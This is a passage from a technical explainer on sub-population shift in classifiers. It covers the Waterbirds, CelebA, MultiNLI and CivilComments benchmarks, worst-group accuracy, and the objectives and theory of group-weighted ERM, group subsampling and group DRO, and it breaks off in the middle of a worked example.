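# Group-weighted training, subsampling of large groups and group distributionally robust optimisation as remedies for sub-population shift

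## Sub-population shift and the data sets used to study it

Sub-population shift is a change in the proportions of different groups between a machine-learning model's training data and the data it is later used on, while the cases within each group stay the same. For example, a diagnostic model might train on hospital records in which most patients with a disease are men, then be used in a clinic where half of those with the disease are women. If the model often misses the disease in women, its error rate in the clinic will be higher than its developers measured, even though the clinic's patients are no different in kind from those in the records.

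The models at issue are classifiers, which take an input x, such as a photograph, and return a label y, such as a type of bird. Each example also belongs to a group g. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, split the training distribution and the test distribution into the same two factors:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y,g,x)=p_{\text{train}}(g)\,p(y,x\mid g)$$

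$$p_{\text{test}}(y,g,x)=p_{\text{test}}(g)\,p(y,x\mid g)$$

The first factor, p(g), is the share of each group, and it is the only factor that changes between training and test time. The second describes the inputs and labels within a group, and it has no subscript because it stays the same. A fixed classifier therefore has the same expected accuracy on each group before and after the shift, and its overall accuracy is the mean of the group accuracies, weighted by the groups' current shares. Overall accuracy is lowest when every example comes from the group on which the classifier does worst. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the accuracies measured separately on each group, is therefore a lower bound on overall accuracy for any mixture of the groups, and it is the main number that researchers in this field report.

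A shift to groups that are absent from the training data is a different problem, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call domain generalisation in *WILDS*, a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift. Their example is a model trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used at others. However, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, count attributes missing from the training data as one kind of sub-population shift, while Holstege and colleagues leave that case out. The narrower meaning suits remedies that reweight or discard training examples, since neither can add a missing group. The two problems are not sharply separated, because, as Koh and colleagues point out, a group may be present in training but extremely rare.

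### How ordinary training fails on rare groups

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function gives each example a number that is large when the model's prediction is far from the correct label, and training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the mean of these numbers small over all n training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

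Every example counts equally in this mean, so a group counts in proportion to its size.

Developers usually divide their data into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set. They use the validation set, which plays no part in the fitting, to choose between versions of the model, such as ones trained for different lengths of time. They use the test set only for the final measurement.

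Large neural networks can often fit every training example, bringing their training error to zero. A network that does this is called an interpolating model. Regularisation is any technique used to prevent this perfect fit, and two forms matter most here. Weight decay, or an L2 penalty, keeps the parameters small by adding λ times the sum of their squares to the loss. Early stopping ends training after a few epochs (passes through the training set), before the model has fitted every example. Mild regularisation of either kind may not be enough. For example, a standard image network with the usual λ of 0.0001 can still reach zero training error.

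The usual illustration of the problem is a classifier that must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. The background is a spurious attribute because it is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it; a duck in a forest is still a waterbird. Label and background together define four groups. The majority groups are waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and the minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

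A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of images sampled in the training proportions but wrong on every image in both minority groups, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero. If each type of bird appeared equally often on each background, the classifier's overall accuracy would drop to 50%.

Real networks use the bird as well as the background, but they show the same pattern. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network on this task by ERM and measured 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but 60.0% on the worst group. The network had classified every training image correctly, including the mismatched ones, so it had failed to generalise from the rare training images to new images of the same kind. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*,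 explain this by memorisation. A network can rely on the background for most of the data and memorise the few exceptions individually, which brings the training loss to zero without the network learning what a waterbird looks like on land.

### The four benchmarks

Most of the evidence on remedies comes from four data sets, two of images and two of text. Their training sets divide into groups as follows.

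| Data set | Label | Count by attribute | Count by attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (4,795) | Landbird | Land background: 3,498 | Water background: 184 |
| | Waterbird | Land background: 56 | Water background: 1,057 |
| CelebA (162,770) | Blond | Women: 22,880 | Men: 1,387 |
| | Not blond | Women: 71,629 | Men: 66,874 |
| MultiNLI (206,175) | Contradiction | No negation word: 57,498 | Negation word: 11,158 |
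| | Entailment | No negation word: 67,376 | Negation word: 1,521 |
| | Neutral | No negation word: 66,630 | Negation word: 1,992 |
| CivilComments (269,038) | Not toxic | Identity mentioned: 90,337 | None mentioned: 148,186 |
| | Toxic | Identity mentioned: 17,784 | None mentioned: 12,731 |

**Waterbirds** is the bird task just described. Sagawa and colleagues built it from photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds data set, which also provides each bird's species and exact outline. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. Ocean and natural lake scenes served as water backgrounds, and bamboo and broadleaf forests as land backgrounds. Because they chose the background for each bird, they could set the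 95% correlation exactly.

Published group counts for Waterbirds conflict. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the data set, give waterbirds on land as the smallest group, and the counts in Holstege and colleagues and in *ExMap* (2024) agree. Idrissi and colleagues list the counts with both the bird labels and the backgrounds swapped, which makes landbirds on water the smallest group, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) repeats the mistake.

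**CelebA** consists of unaltered photographs of celebrities' faces, which annotators had already tagged with many traits. Sagawa and colleagues made it a benchmark by choosing blond hair as the label and sex as the spurious attribute, and they kept the official training, validation and test split. In the data set, 24.2% of the women are blond, compared with 2.0% of the men, so being male is strong evidence against blond hair, but being female is only weak evidence for it. Blond men are therefore the group at risk of being misclassified.

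**MultiNLI** is a data set for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote much of the material and tended to use negations when asked for a contradiction. The spurious attribute is therefore whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Of the pairs with such a word, 76.1% are contradictions, compared with 30.0% of the rest. The smallest group is entailment with a negation word.

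The official MultiNLI test set could not be used to measure group accuracies because its labels are withheld for an online leaderboard. Sagawa and colleagues therefore pooled the public data, shuffled them and split them into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. The unusually large shares for validation and testing leave enough examples of the rare groups to estimate accuracy on them. Holstege and colleagues use a smaller version with 50,000 training pairs and two labels, contradiction and everything else, so their MultiNLI figures are not directly comparable with those from the six-group version.

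**CivilComments** holds comments that readers left on online news articles. At least ten crowdworkers judged whether each comment was toxic, and the majority vote became its label. Annotators also marked which demographic identities each comment mentioned, regardless of who wrote it. Koh and colleagues reduced these identities to eight: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. A classifier may learn to treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity and flag harmless comments. Koh and colleagues split the data at random by article, so that all comments on an article fall in the same set, with 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing.

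Its groups are less clear-cut than those of the other three. For evaluation, Koh and colleagues combine the eight identities with the two labels to form 16 groups, and report the lowest accuracy among them. Splitting by label matters because a classifier could be equally accurate on two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other. The 16 groups overlap, since a comment may mention several identities, and they omit comments that mention none. In the test set they range from 14,179 non-toxic comments that mention women to 520 toxic comments that mention other religions. Methods that need each training example in exactly one group cannot use these groups directly, so Idrissi and colleagues train group DRO, one of the remedies introduced below, on the four coarse groups in the table. Yang and colleagues use another version, with 148,304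 training comments and a smallest group of 1,003.

The four data sets differ in how well the attribute predicts the class. On Waterbirds, a rule that always answered "landbird" would be right on 76.8% of the training images, and a rule based on the background alone would be right on 95.0%. On CelebA, always answering "not blond" is right 85.1% of the time, and a rule based on the person's sex alone would do no better, because most women in the data are not blond either. The negation words in MultiNLI are informative where they occur, but they occur in only about 7% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore class MultiNLI as attribute imbalance, meaning that some attribute values are rare, and not as spurious correlation. Waterbirds is an extreme case, so a remedy that works on it may behave differently where the attribute predicts the class less well.

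### Measuring accuracy when the test set is balanced

The Waterbirds training set is heavily skewed, but in the validation set (1,199 images) and the test set (5,794 images) Sagawa and colleagues placed half of the landbirds on land and half on water, and did the same with the waterbirds. Landbirds still outnumber waterbirds in both sets. This difference between the training and evaluation data affects how to read every result on Waterbirds.

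They did so because the data set is small. In the training proportions, the test set would contain about 68 waterbirds on land and the validation set about 14, so one validation image would change that group's accuracy by seven percentage points. The same step was impossible for CelebA and MultiNLI, because nobody can manufacture more examples of their rare groups.

A plain count of correct answers on such a test set would not show how the classifier does on data like those it trained on. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compute the accuracy on each group first and then weight the groups by their shares of the training set:

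$$\text{average accuracy}=\sum_{g} p_{\text{train}}(g)\cdot \text{accuracy}_g$$

Later work such as *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) follows the same convention. Waterbirds on land then make up 1.2% of the weight in average accuracy on Waterbirds, so a classifier can misclassify most of them and still score above 95%.

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the group accuracies, with every group weighted equally. A classifier that used only the background on Waterbirds would have an average accuracy of 95%, a balanced accuracy of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Terminology varies between papers. Holstege and colleagues call this equal-weight mean "weighted average accuracy", while Yang and colleagues call accuracy on group-balanced data "adjusted accuracy" and use "balanced accuracy" for a mean over classes.

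The balanced validation set is harder to defend than the balanced test set. In practice a developer would normally draw the validation set at random from the available data, so it would be as skewed as the training set. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would then be noisier. They balanced the set to compare methods under stable settings. Holstege and colleagues draw the Waterbirds validation set at random for realism, and add that the balanced version favours methods that fit a model on the validation data. Waterbirds results obtained with the usual balanced set therefore assume a validation set rich in rare cases, which many real projects would lack.

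All four data sets come with a group label for each training example, and three simple remedies use these labels. Group-weighted ERM multiplies each example's loss by a fixed weight that depends on its group. Group subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until all are as small as the smallest. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the group whose loss is currently highest. All three have drawbacks. On Waterbirds, subsampling would leave 224 of the 4,795 images. Weighting the groups equally would keep every image but give a quarter of the total weight to the 56 in the smallest group. Group DRO may shift still more weight onto those 56 if their loss stays high.

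## How each method sets its weights and what it minimises

Group-weighted ERM, group subsampling and group DRO all work with the mean training loss of each group. For a group g with n_g training examples, this is

$$\hat L_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) multiplies each group's average loss by the group's share of the training data, n_g/n, and minimises the sum. On Waterbirds, landbirds on land make up 73% of the images and waterbirds on land 1.2%. Lowering the loss on landbirds on land by 0.01 therefore improves the ERM objective as much as lowering the loss on waterbirds on land by 0.62. The three remedies replace the training shares with other weights.

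### Group-weighted ERM

If w_g is the weight for group g, group-weighted ERM minimises the weighted mean of the losses:

$$\hat\theta_w=\arg\min_\theta\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_{g_i}\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

The weights come from importance weighting, a general technique for estimating an average over one distribution from a sample of another. It multiplies each observation by a likelihood ratio: the observation's probability under the test distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. Under sub-population shift, p(y, x | g) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Only the group shares remain, which gives the weight that Holstege and colleagues use:

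$$w_g=\frac{p_{\text{test}}(g)}{p_{\text{train}}(g)}$$

A group that will be three times as common at test time as in training gets a weight of 3. The developer needs to know each group's share of the training and test data, but does not need a statistical model of what bird photographs look like.

With these weights, the expected weighted loss on training data equals the expected loss on test data, for any fixed parameters θ:

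$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w_g\,\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]=\sum_g p_{\text{train}}(g)\,\frac{p_{\text{test}}(g)}{p_{\text{train}}(g)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\mid g\big]$$

$$=\sum_g p_{\text{test}}(g)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\mid g\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

Statisticians call an estimate with this property unbiased. The proof holds only if every test group has a non-zero share of the training distribution, since otherwise its weight would require division by zero.

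Developers seldom know the test shares in advance. They usually aim for a test set in which all m groups are equally common, so that p_test(g) = 1/m and the weight becomes n/(m n_g). On Waterbirds, which has four groups, this gives:

| Group | Training images | Weight per image |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.13 |
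| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 |

One waterbird on land then counts as much as about 62 landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues define the weights as n/n_g, without the factor 1/m, so each of their weights is four times as large. The ratios between groups are the same, so with no penalty term the same θ minimises the loss.

Whatever the weights, group-weighted ERM minimises the average loss for one chosen mix of groups, which is a weaker aim than doing well on every group. Suppose one classifier has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 on four groups, and another has a loss of 0.4 on each. With equal group weights, their average losses are 0.35 and 0.40, so the first classifier is preferred even though it does badly on the fourth group. That would be a poor choice if the fourth group later made up most of the test data. Equal weights also do not produce equal losses because, as Sagawa and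 colleagues note, some groups are easier to fit than others.

### The cost of large weights

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over all the training sets a developer might have collected, but it can be far off for the one they have. In *Representation Matters*, a study of how the make-up of training data affects accuracy on each group, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) warn that the weighted loss can have high variance when a group is much rarer in training than in the target population. On Waterbirds, a few unusual photographs among the 56 of waterbirds on land can therefore noticeably change the trained classifier.

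The effective sample size is a common measure of the precision lost by weighting examples unequally. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average, and it equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With uniform-target weights, the 4,795 Waterbirds images have an effective sample size of about 652, if individual losses vary by the same amount in every group.

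Holstege and colleagues argue that the likelihood ratio is for this reason usually the wrong weight in a finite sample. They work out the best weight for a linear regression with two groups that differ only in their intercepts, a_0 and a_1. Let p be the share of the total weight that goes to group 1. Setting p to that group's test share, p_test, gives the likelihood-ratio weights, and setting it to the training share, p_train, gives ordinary unweighted regression. For large n, the value that minimises the expected test loss is approximately

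$$p^*=\frac{p_{\text{test}}+\eta\,p_{\text{train}}}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,(a_1-a_0)^2\,p_{\text{train}}(1-p_{\text{train}})}$$

where d is the number of input features and σ² is the variance of the noise. The best weight thus lies between no correction and full correction. Take a group with a training share of 10% and a test share of 50%, 49 features, a noise variance of 1 and intercepts that differ by 1. With 1,000 training examples, the group should get about 36% of the total weight. With 100,000 it should get 49.8%, almost the full correction. The formula holds only for this simple model, but the reason behind it is general: larger weights reduce the bias towards the training mix and increase the variance. Holstege and colleagues go on to tune the group weights on validation data.

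Collecting more examples of the rare group avoids this trade-off. Rolf and colleagues prove that, for a fixed classifier and a fixed total number of examples, the estimate of the weighted loss is most precise when each group's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its losses. If a group's weight is higher than that, a data set with more examples from the group and a smaller weight on each would give an estimate with the same expected value and a lower variance. When losses vary equally in all groups, the best weights are equal, which means collecting the groups in their target proportions.

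### Weighting the loss or balancing the batches

Neural networks train on mini-batches, small random sets of examples. At each step the training program computes the gradient of the batch's loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. A developer can therefore apply group weights in two places.

Loss weighting draws examples uniformly from the training set and multiplies each one's loss by its weight. Group-balanced sampling picks a group, each with probability 1/m, then picks an example at random from within it, and leaves the loss unweighted. It allows repeats, so images from a small group come up again and again. The expected gradient is the same either way. Under loss weighting an example has probability 1/n of being the next one drawn and a weight of n/(m n_g), and under balanced sampling it has probability 1/(m n_g)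 and a weight of 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{m\,n_{g_i}}\nabla\ell_i=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m\,n_{g_i}}\nabla\ell_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g}\nabla\hat L_g$$

*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) shows that both uniform sampling and sampling by group give unbiased gradients for its own training algorithm.

Individual steps differ considerably, however. Sagawa and colleagues train on Waterbirds with batches of 128 images. Under uniform sampling, a batch contains 1.5 waterbirds on land on average. About 22% of batches contain none, so the smallest group contributes nothing to the gradient on those steps, while on others it contributes one or two images, each weighted by 21.4. Under balanced sampling, about 32 images in each batch come from each group, so the gradient is steadier.

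Balanced sampling also changes what an epoch covers. In 4,795 draws, each waterbird on land appears about 21 times, while about 71% of the landbirds on land do not appear, but they remain in the pool and will appear in later epochs.

Papers do not always make clear whether they weight the loss or change how often examples are sampled. Sagawa and colleagues call their method upweighting but implement it with balanced sampling, citing an earlier study that found this more effective than similar schemes. Idrissi and colleagues also change the sampling probabilities and leave the loss unchanged. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) treats upsampling and upweighting as separate methods and finds that worst-group accuracy can evolve differently under each during training.

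### Group subsampling

Group subsampling randomly draws n_min examples without replacement from each group, where n_min is the size of the smallest group, and then applies ordinary ERM to the resulting m × n_min examples. Idrissi and colleagues draw this subset once and use it throughout training, so the network is never trained on the discarded examples.

Subsampling discards most of the data on all four benchmarks. It keeps 224 Waterbirds images (4.7%), 5,548 CelebA images (3.4%), 9,126 MultiNLI pairs (4.4%) and, with the four coarse groups, 50,924 CivilComments comments (18.9%). Training is much faster as a result. Idrissi and colleagues report an average over the four data sets of 5 minutes per epoch for subsampling, compared with 33 for group-balanced sampling and 39 for group DRO.

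If S_g is the set of examples kept from group g, the objective is

$$\hat L_{\text{sub}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{m\,n_{\min}}\sum_g\sum_{i\in S_g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Each example in group g has a probability of n_min/n_g of staying in the data. On Waterbirds this is 100% for waterbirds on land, 30% for landbirds on water, 5.3% for waterbirds on water and 1.6% for landbirds on land. Averaging the objective over all possible draws gives

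$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\hat L_{\text{sub}}(\theta)\big]=\frac{1}{m\,n_{\min}}\sum_g\frac{n_{\min}}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_g\hat L_g(\theta)$$

This is the group-weighted loss for equal group shares. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise via Regularized Annotation* that, with unlimited data, subsampling and weighting have the same objective and therefore the same solutions.

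In practice, training minimises the loss on a single draw, which is less precise than the weighted loss on the full data. Assuming, as before, that losses vary equally in every group, the balanced subset of Waterbirds has an effective sample size of 224, compared with 652 for group weighting. Discarding 95% of the images therefore reduces the effective sample size by only about two thirds, because the 56 images in the smallest group limit the precision of both methods. This calculation is for a fixed classifier, so it leaves out anything the network could have learned about birds in general from the discarded images.

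A smaller data set is also easier to fit perfectly. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses this effect for last-layer retraining with two classes, one of them rare. Cutting the common class to the size of the rare one multiplies the ratio of features to examples by 1/(2π), where π is the rare class's share of the data, so a share of 5% raises the ratio tenfold. In the paper's theoretical comparison, the two methods perform equally when examples far outnumber features, but subsampling does increasingly worse than the other method as the ratio of features to examples grows.

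The result also depends on which examples are kept. Two developers who subsample Waterbirds in the same way will both keep the 56 waterbirds on land, but their landbirds on land will be almost entirely different. Stromberg and colleagues find in their experiments that results vary significantly more with subsampling methods than with weighting methods. Training on several draws and combining the resulting models can reduce this variation. Deep feature reweighting, a last-layer retraining method that Holstege and colleagues describe, does this. Drawing a new subsample at every epoch would also use more of the data, but the procedure would then resemble group-balanced sampling.

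### The objective of group DRO

Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, is a family of methods that prepare for many possible test distributions at once. The developer specifies a collection of distributions 𝒬, called the uncertainty set, and minimises the expected loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

Here "sup", for supremum, can be read as "the largest value". The choice of uncertainty set matters a great deal. A common choice is every distribution within some distance of the training distribution, but Sagawa and colleagues point out that a broad set of this kind can include implausible distributions and lead to overly pessimistic models. Group DRO restricts the set to mixtures of the known groups. Each mixture has weights q_1, ..., q_m that are at least zero and sum to one, so the problem becomes

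$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{q}\;\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g L_g(\theta)$$

where L_g is the expected loss on group g. As with accuracy, the worst possible mixture consists entirely of the worst group, so

$$\sup_q\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)=\max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Preparing for every possible mix of groups thus means minimising the loss of the worst group. The formula does not include the test mix, so the developer does not have to guess it. Training uses the measured loss $\hat L_g$ in place of L_g. Group DRO favours the classifier above with a loss of 0.4 on every group over the one with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1. When the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima), some fixed set of group weights would lead to the same solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem.

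The guarantee covers only changes in the mix of groups. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) argue that a few dozen training examples may represent a minority group poorly, so the test data may also differ from the training data within that group. They enlarge the uncertainty set so that each group's distribution can also move a limited distance, and they set a larger limit for smaller groups.

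The maximum also makes the objective sensitive to a single very hard group. If one group has a high loss that no classifier could reduce, improvements on all the others may leave the objective unchanged. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, describe a variant that caps the weight on any one group. With four groups and a cap of 0.5, for example, it minimises the average loss of the two groups with the highest losses.

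### How the algorithm works

The most direct way to minimise the worst group's loss would be to measure all the group losses, train for a step on whichever is highest, and repeat. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses this procedure as a rough summary of group DRO. An earlier algorithm did pick the worst group at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Theirs keeps a weight q_g for every group and changes the weights gradually. It starts from initial parameters θ and initial weights q, normally 1/m for each group, and repeats five operations:

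1. Pick a group g at random, with the same probability for every group.
2. Pick an example (x, y) at random from that group.
3. Multiply the group's weight by an exponential of the example's loss, $q_g\leftarrow q_g\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;x,y))$. The step size η_q controls how fast the weights move.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
5. Update the parameters by a gradient step scaled by the group's weight, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;x,y)$, where η_θ is the usual learning rate.

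Operations 3 and 4 increase the weighted loss by raising the weights of high-loss groups relative to the rest, while operation 5 updates the parameters to reduce it. Papers often describe the algorithm as a two-player game because these updates have opposite effects on the same quantity.

In practice each step uses a mini-batch. *CTC-DRO* (2025), a paper on multilingual speech recognition, describes this version in full. It computes each group's mean loss within the batch, updates every group's weight from that mean, and then takes one gradient step on the weighted sum of the means. Because it uses means, a group does not gain influence by having more examples in the batch. But a group with no examples in the batch has no mean, so rare groups can miss updates under ordinary sampling. The sample commands that Sagawa and colleagues published with their code turn on group-balanced sampling along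 with group DRO. Balanced batches supply enough examples to measure each group's loss, which is then weighted by q.

Sagawa and colleagues report that an epoch of group DRO takes less than 5% longer than one of ordinary training.

A worked example on Waterbirds shows how the weights change. Suppose the four groups start with equal weights and have the losses in the table below, and η_q is 0.1, the value Idrissi and colleagues use. Each update covers all four groups, as in the mini-batch version.

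| Group | Loss | Starting weight | After 1 update | After 50 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.004 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.252 | 0.047 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2 | 0.250 | 0.267 | 0.943 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.242 | 0.006 |

For waterbirds on land, the first update multiplies the weight of 0.25 by exp(0.12), or 1.127, and dividing by the new total gives 0.267. This small change compounds over repeated updates. If the losses stayed fixed, waterbirds on land would have 94% of the weight after 50 updates, and each of the 56 images would count about 81 times as much as in ordinary ERM, compared with 21.4 times under uniform weighting. In real training, the extra weight normally reduces the loss on waterbirds on land, and the weights then change more slowly or shift towards another group.

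After t updates from equal weights, q_g is proportional to the exponential of η_q times the sum of the group's losses so far. Idrissi and colleagues' summary of q_g as proportional to the group's current error is therefore loose. A group that was hard early in training keeps a high weight after its loss has fallen to match the others', and loses that weight only when its loss drops below theirs. If the network fits every training example and all the losses reach zero, the multiplier becomes exp(0) = 1 for every group and the weights stop changing.

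### Convergence and faster algorithms

Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss when the loss is convex. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the parameters over T steps. The remaining error is

$$\varepsilon_T=\max_g L_g(\bar\theta)-\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta)$$

and its expected value satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T]\le 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}}$$

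The constants B_Θ, B_∇ and B_ℓ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the losses. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the bound. The convexity condition holds for a linear classifier with a standard loss, such as the final layer in last-layer retraining, but not for a whole neural network, where Sagawa and colleagues rely on experiments to show that the algorithm behaves well. When the examples come from a fixed training set, the algorithm is guaranteed a low worst-group loss only on that set, and the loss on new data may be much higher.

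The factor m in front of the square root makes the bound weak when there are many groups. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of m² log m/ε² examples. This factor comes from choosing groups uniformly in operation 1. If nearly all the weight is on one of 100 groups, 99 steps out of 100 go to groups whose gradients barely count, so the estimate of the weighted gradient is very noisy.

Soma and colleagues instead pick each group with probability q_g, so most steps go to the groups with the largest current weights. They report that this reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about m, and they prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of m/ε² examples in general. In *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) argue that the analysis of this faster algorithm does not fully account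 for how later losses depend on earlier random choices. They give two algorithms that need on the order of m log m/ε² examples. One draws an example from every group at each step. The other draws a single example and uses methods for multi-armed bandits, the problem of choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. Zhang and colleagues also adapt the method to groups with unequal amounts of data, so that the loss on larger groups converges faster.

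Other papers exploit special features of the problem. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) deals with a fixed training set. In this setting, variance reduction, which makes gradient estimates less noisy, lets computation grow with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², and the paper improves on an existing variance-reduction method. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization via a Novel Notion* (2024) shows that fewer examples suffice when only a few groups are ever close to being the worst. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) develops an algorithm for a single artificial neuron, a far simpler model than the networks used on the benchmarks.

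These gains are limited on the field's benchmarks. Waterbirds and CelebA have four groups each, so removing a factor of m from the bound saves at most about three quarters of the steps. The savings would be far larger with hundreds of groups.

### The group adjustment

A low training loss is a less reliable sign of a low test loss when a group is small. In one of their regularised group DRO models on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test data for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point for the largest. They therefore add a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups:

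$$\hat\theta_{\text{adj}}=\arg\min_\theta\max_g\left\{\hat L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

The added term roughly estimates how much higher the group's loss will be on new data. Its form follows theoretical bounds in which the gap between training and test loss shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The developer chooses the constant C using validation data, and Sagawa and colleagues try whole numbers from 0 to 5.

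With C = 2 on Waterbirds, the adjustment adds 0.27 to the loss of waterbirds on land, 0.15 to landbirds on water, 0.06 to waterbirds on water and 0.03 to landbirds on land. For the adjusted losses to be equal, waterbirds on land must have a training loss 0.23 lower than landbirds on land. If C is too large, the small groups improve while the large ones get worse.

The term does not depend on θ, so it has no gradient and affects training only by changing which group counts as the worst. The algorithm includes it in the update of q. It would have no effect in ERM or group-weighted ERM, where it would add the same constant to the objective for every θ. When every training loss is zero, the adjusted losses still differ, so weight continues to shift towards the smallest group.

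### Requirements of the three methods

All three methods need a group label for every training example, but the classifier does not use group labels at test time. Idrissi and colleagues also use group labels in the validation set to choose each method's settings by worst-group accuracy. They count four settings to tune for ordinary ERM: learning rate, weight decay, batch size and stopping epoch. Group-balanced sampling and subsampling have the same four, and group DRO adds the step size η_q.

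| | Group-weighted ERM | Group subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Average loss for one chosen test mix, usually equal group shares | Average loss for equal group shares, measured on one random subset | Loss of the worst group |
| Weights | Fixed before training | Fixed before training: equal for kept examples, zero for the rest | Change at every step |
| Waterbirds images available for training | 4,795 | 224 | 4,795 |
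| Settings beyond those of ERM | None, once the developer has chosen the target mix | None | Step size η_q, and C with the group adjustment |
| Group labels | Training set, and validation set for choosing settings | Training set, and validation set for choosing settings | Training set, and validation set for choosing settings |

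## What theory says about when the three methods differ

Group-weighted ERM, group subsampling and group DRO minimise different quantities but can produce the same classifier, depending on the shape of the loss and whether the model can fit every training example. When the classifiers differ, the size of the smallest group limits how accurate any of them can be.

### Group DRO as group-weighted ERM with special weights

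As noted above, when the loss is convex, a group DRO solution also minimises a weighted loss for some fixed set of group weights. Sagawa and colleagues prove this with a standard result about two-player games. Write the weighted loss as

$$h(\theta,q)=\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

where q is a mix of the groups, as in the group DRO objective. This function is convex in θ and linear in q. If the set of allowed parameters is also convex, closed and bounded, the order of minimising and maximising makes no difference:

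$$\min_\theta\max_q h(\theta,q)=\max_q\min_\theta h(\theta,q)$$

Let θ* be the group DRO solution, which solves the left-hand problem. Let q* solve the right-hand problem, so that q* is the mix of groups on which even the best classifier has the highest loss. The equation then becomes

$$\max_q h(\theta^*,q)=\min_\theta h(\theta,q^*)$$

The left side is at least h(θ*, q*), because q* is one of the mixes that the maximum ranges over. The right side is at most h(θ*, q*), because θ* is one of the candidates for the minimum. The two sides are equal, so both equal h(θ*, q*), which means that θ* minimises the loss weighted by q*. A developer who knew q* could run group-weighted ERM, with group g's weight set to q*_g divided by the group's training share. But if several parameter settings minimised that weighted loss, training might find one other than θ*.

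The difficulty is that nobody knows q* in advance. Take a made-up model with a single parameter θ and two groups, with losses

$$L_1(\theta)=\theta^2,\qquad L_2(\theta)=(\theta-1)^2+0.5$$

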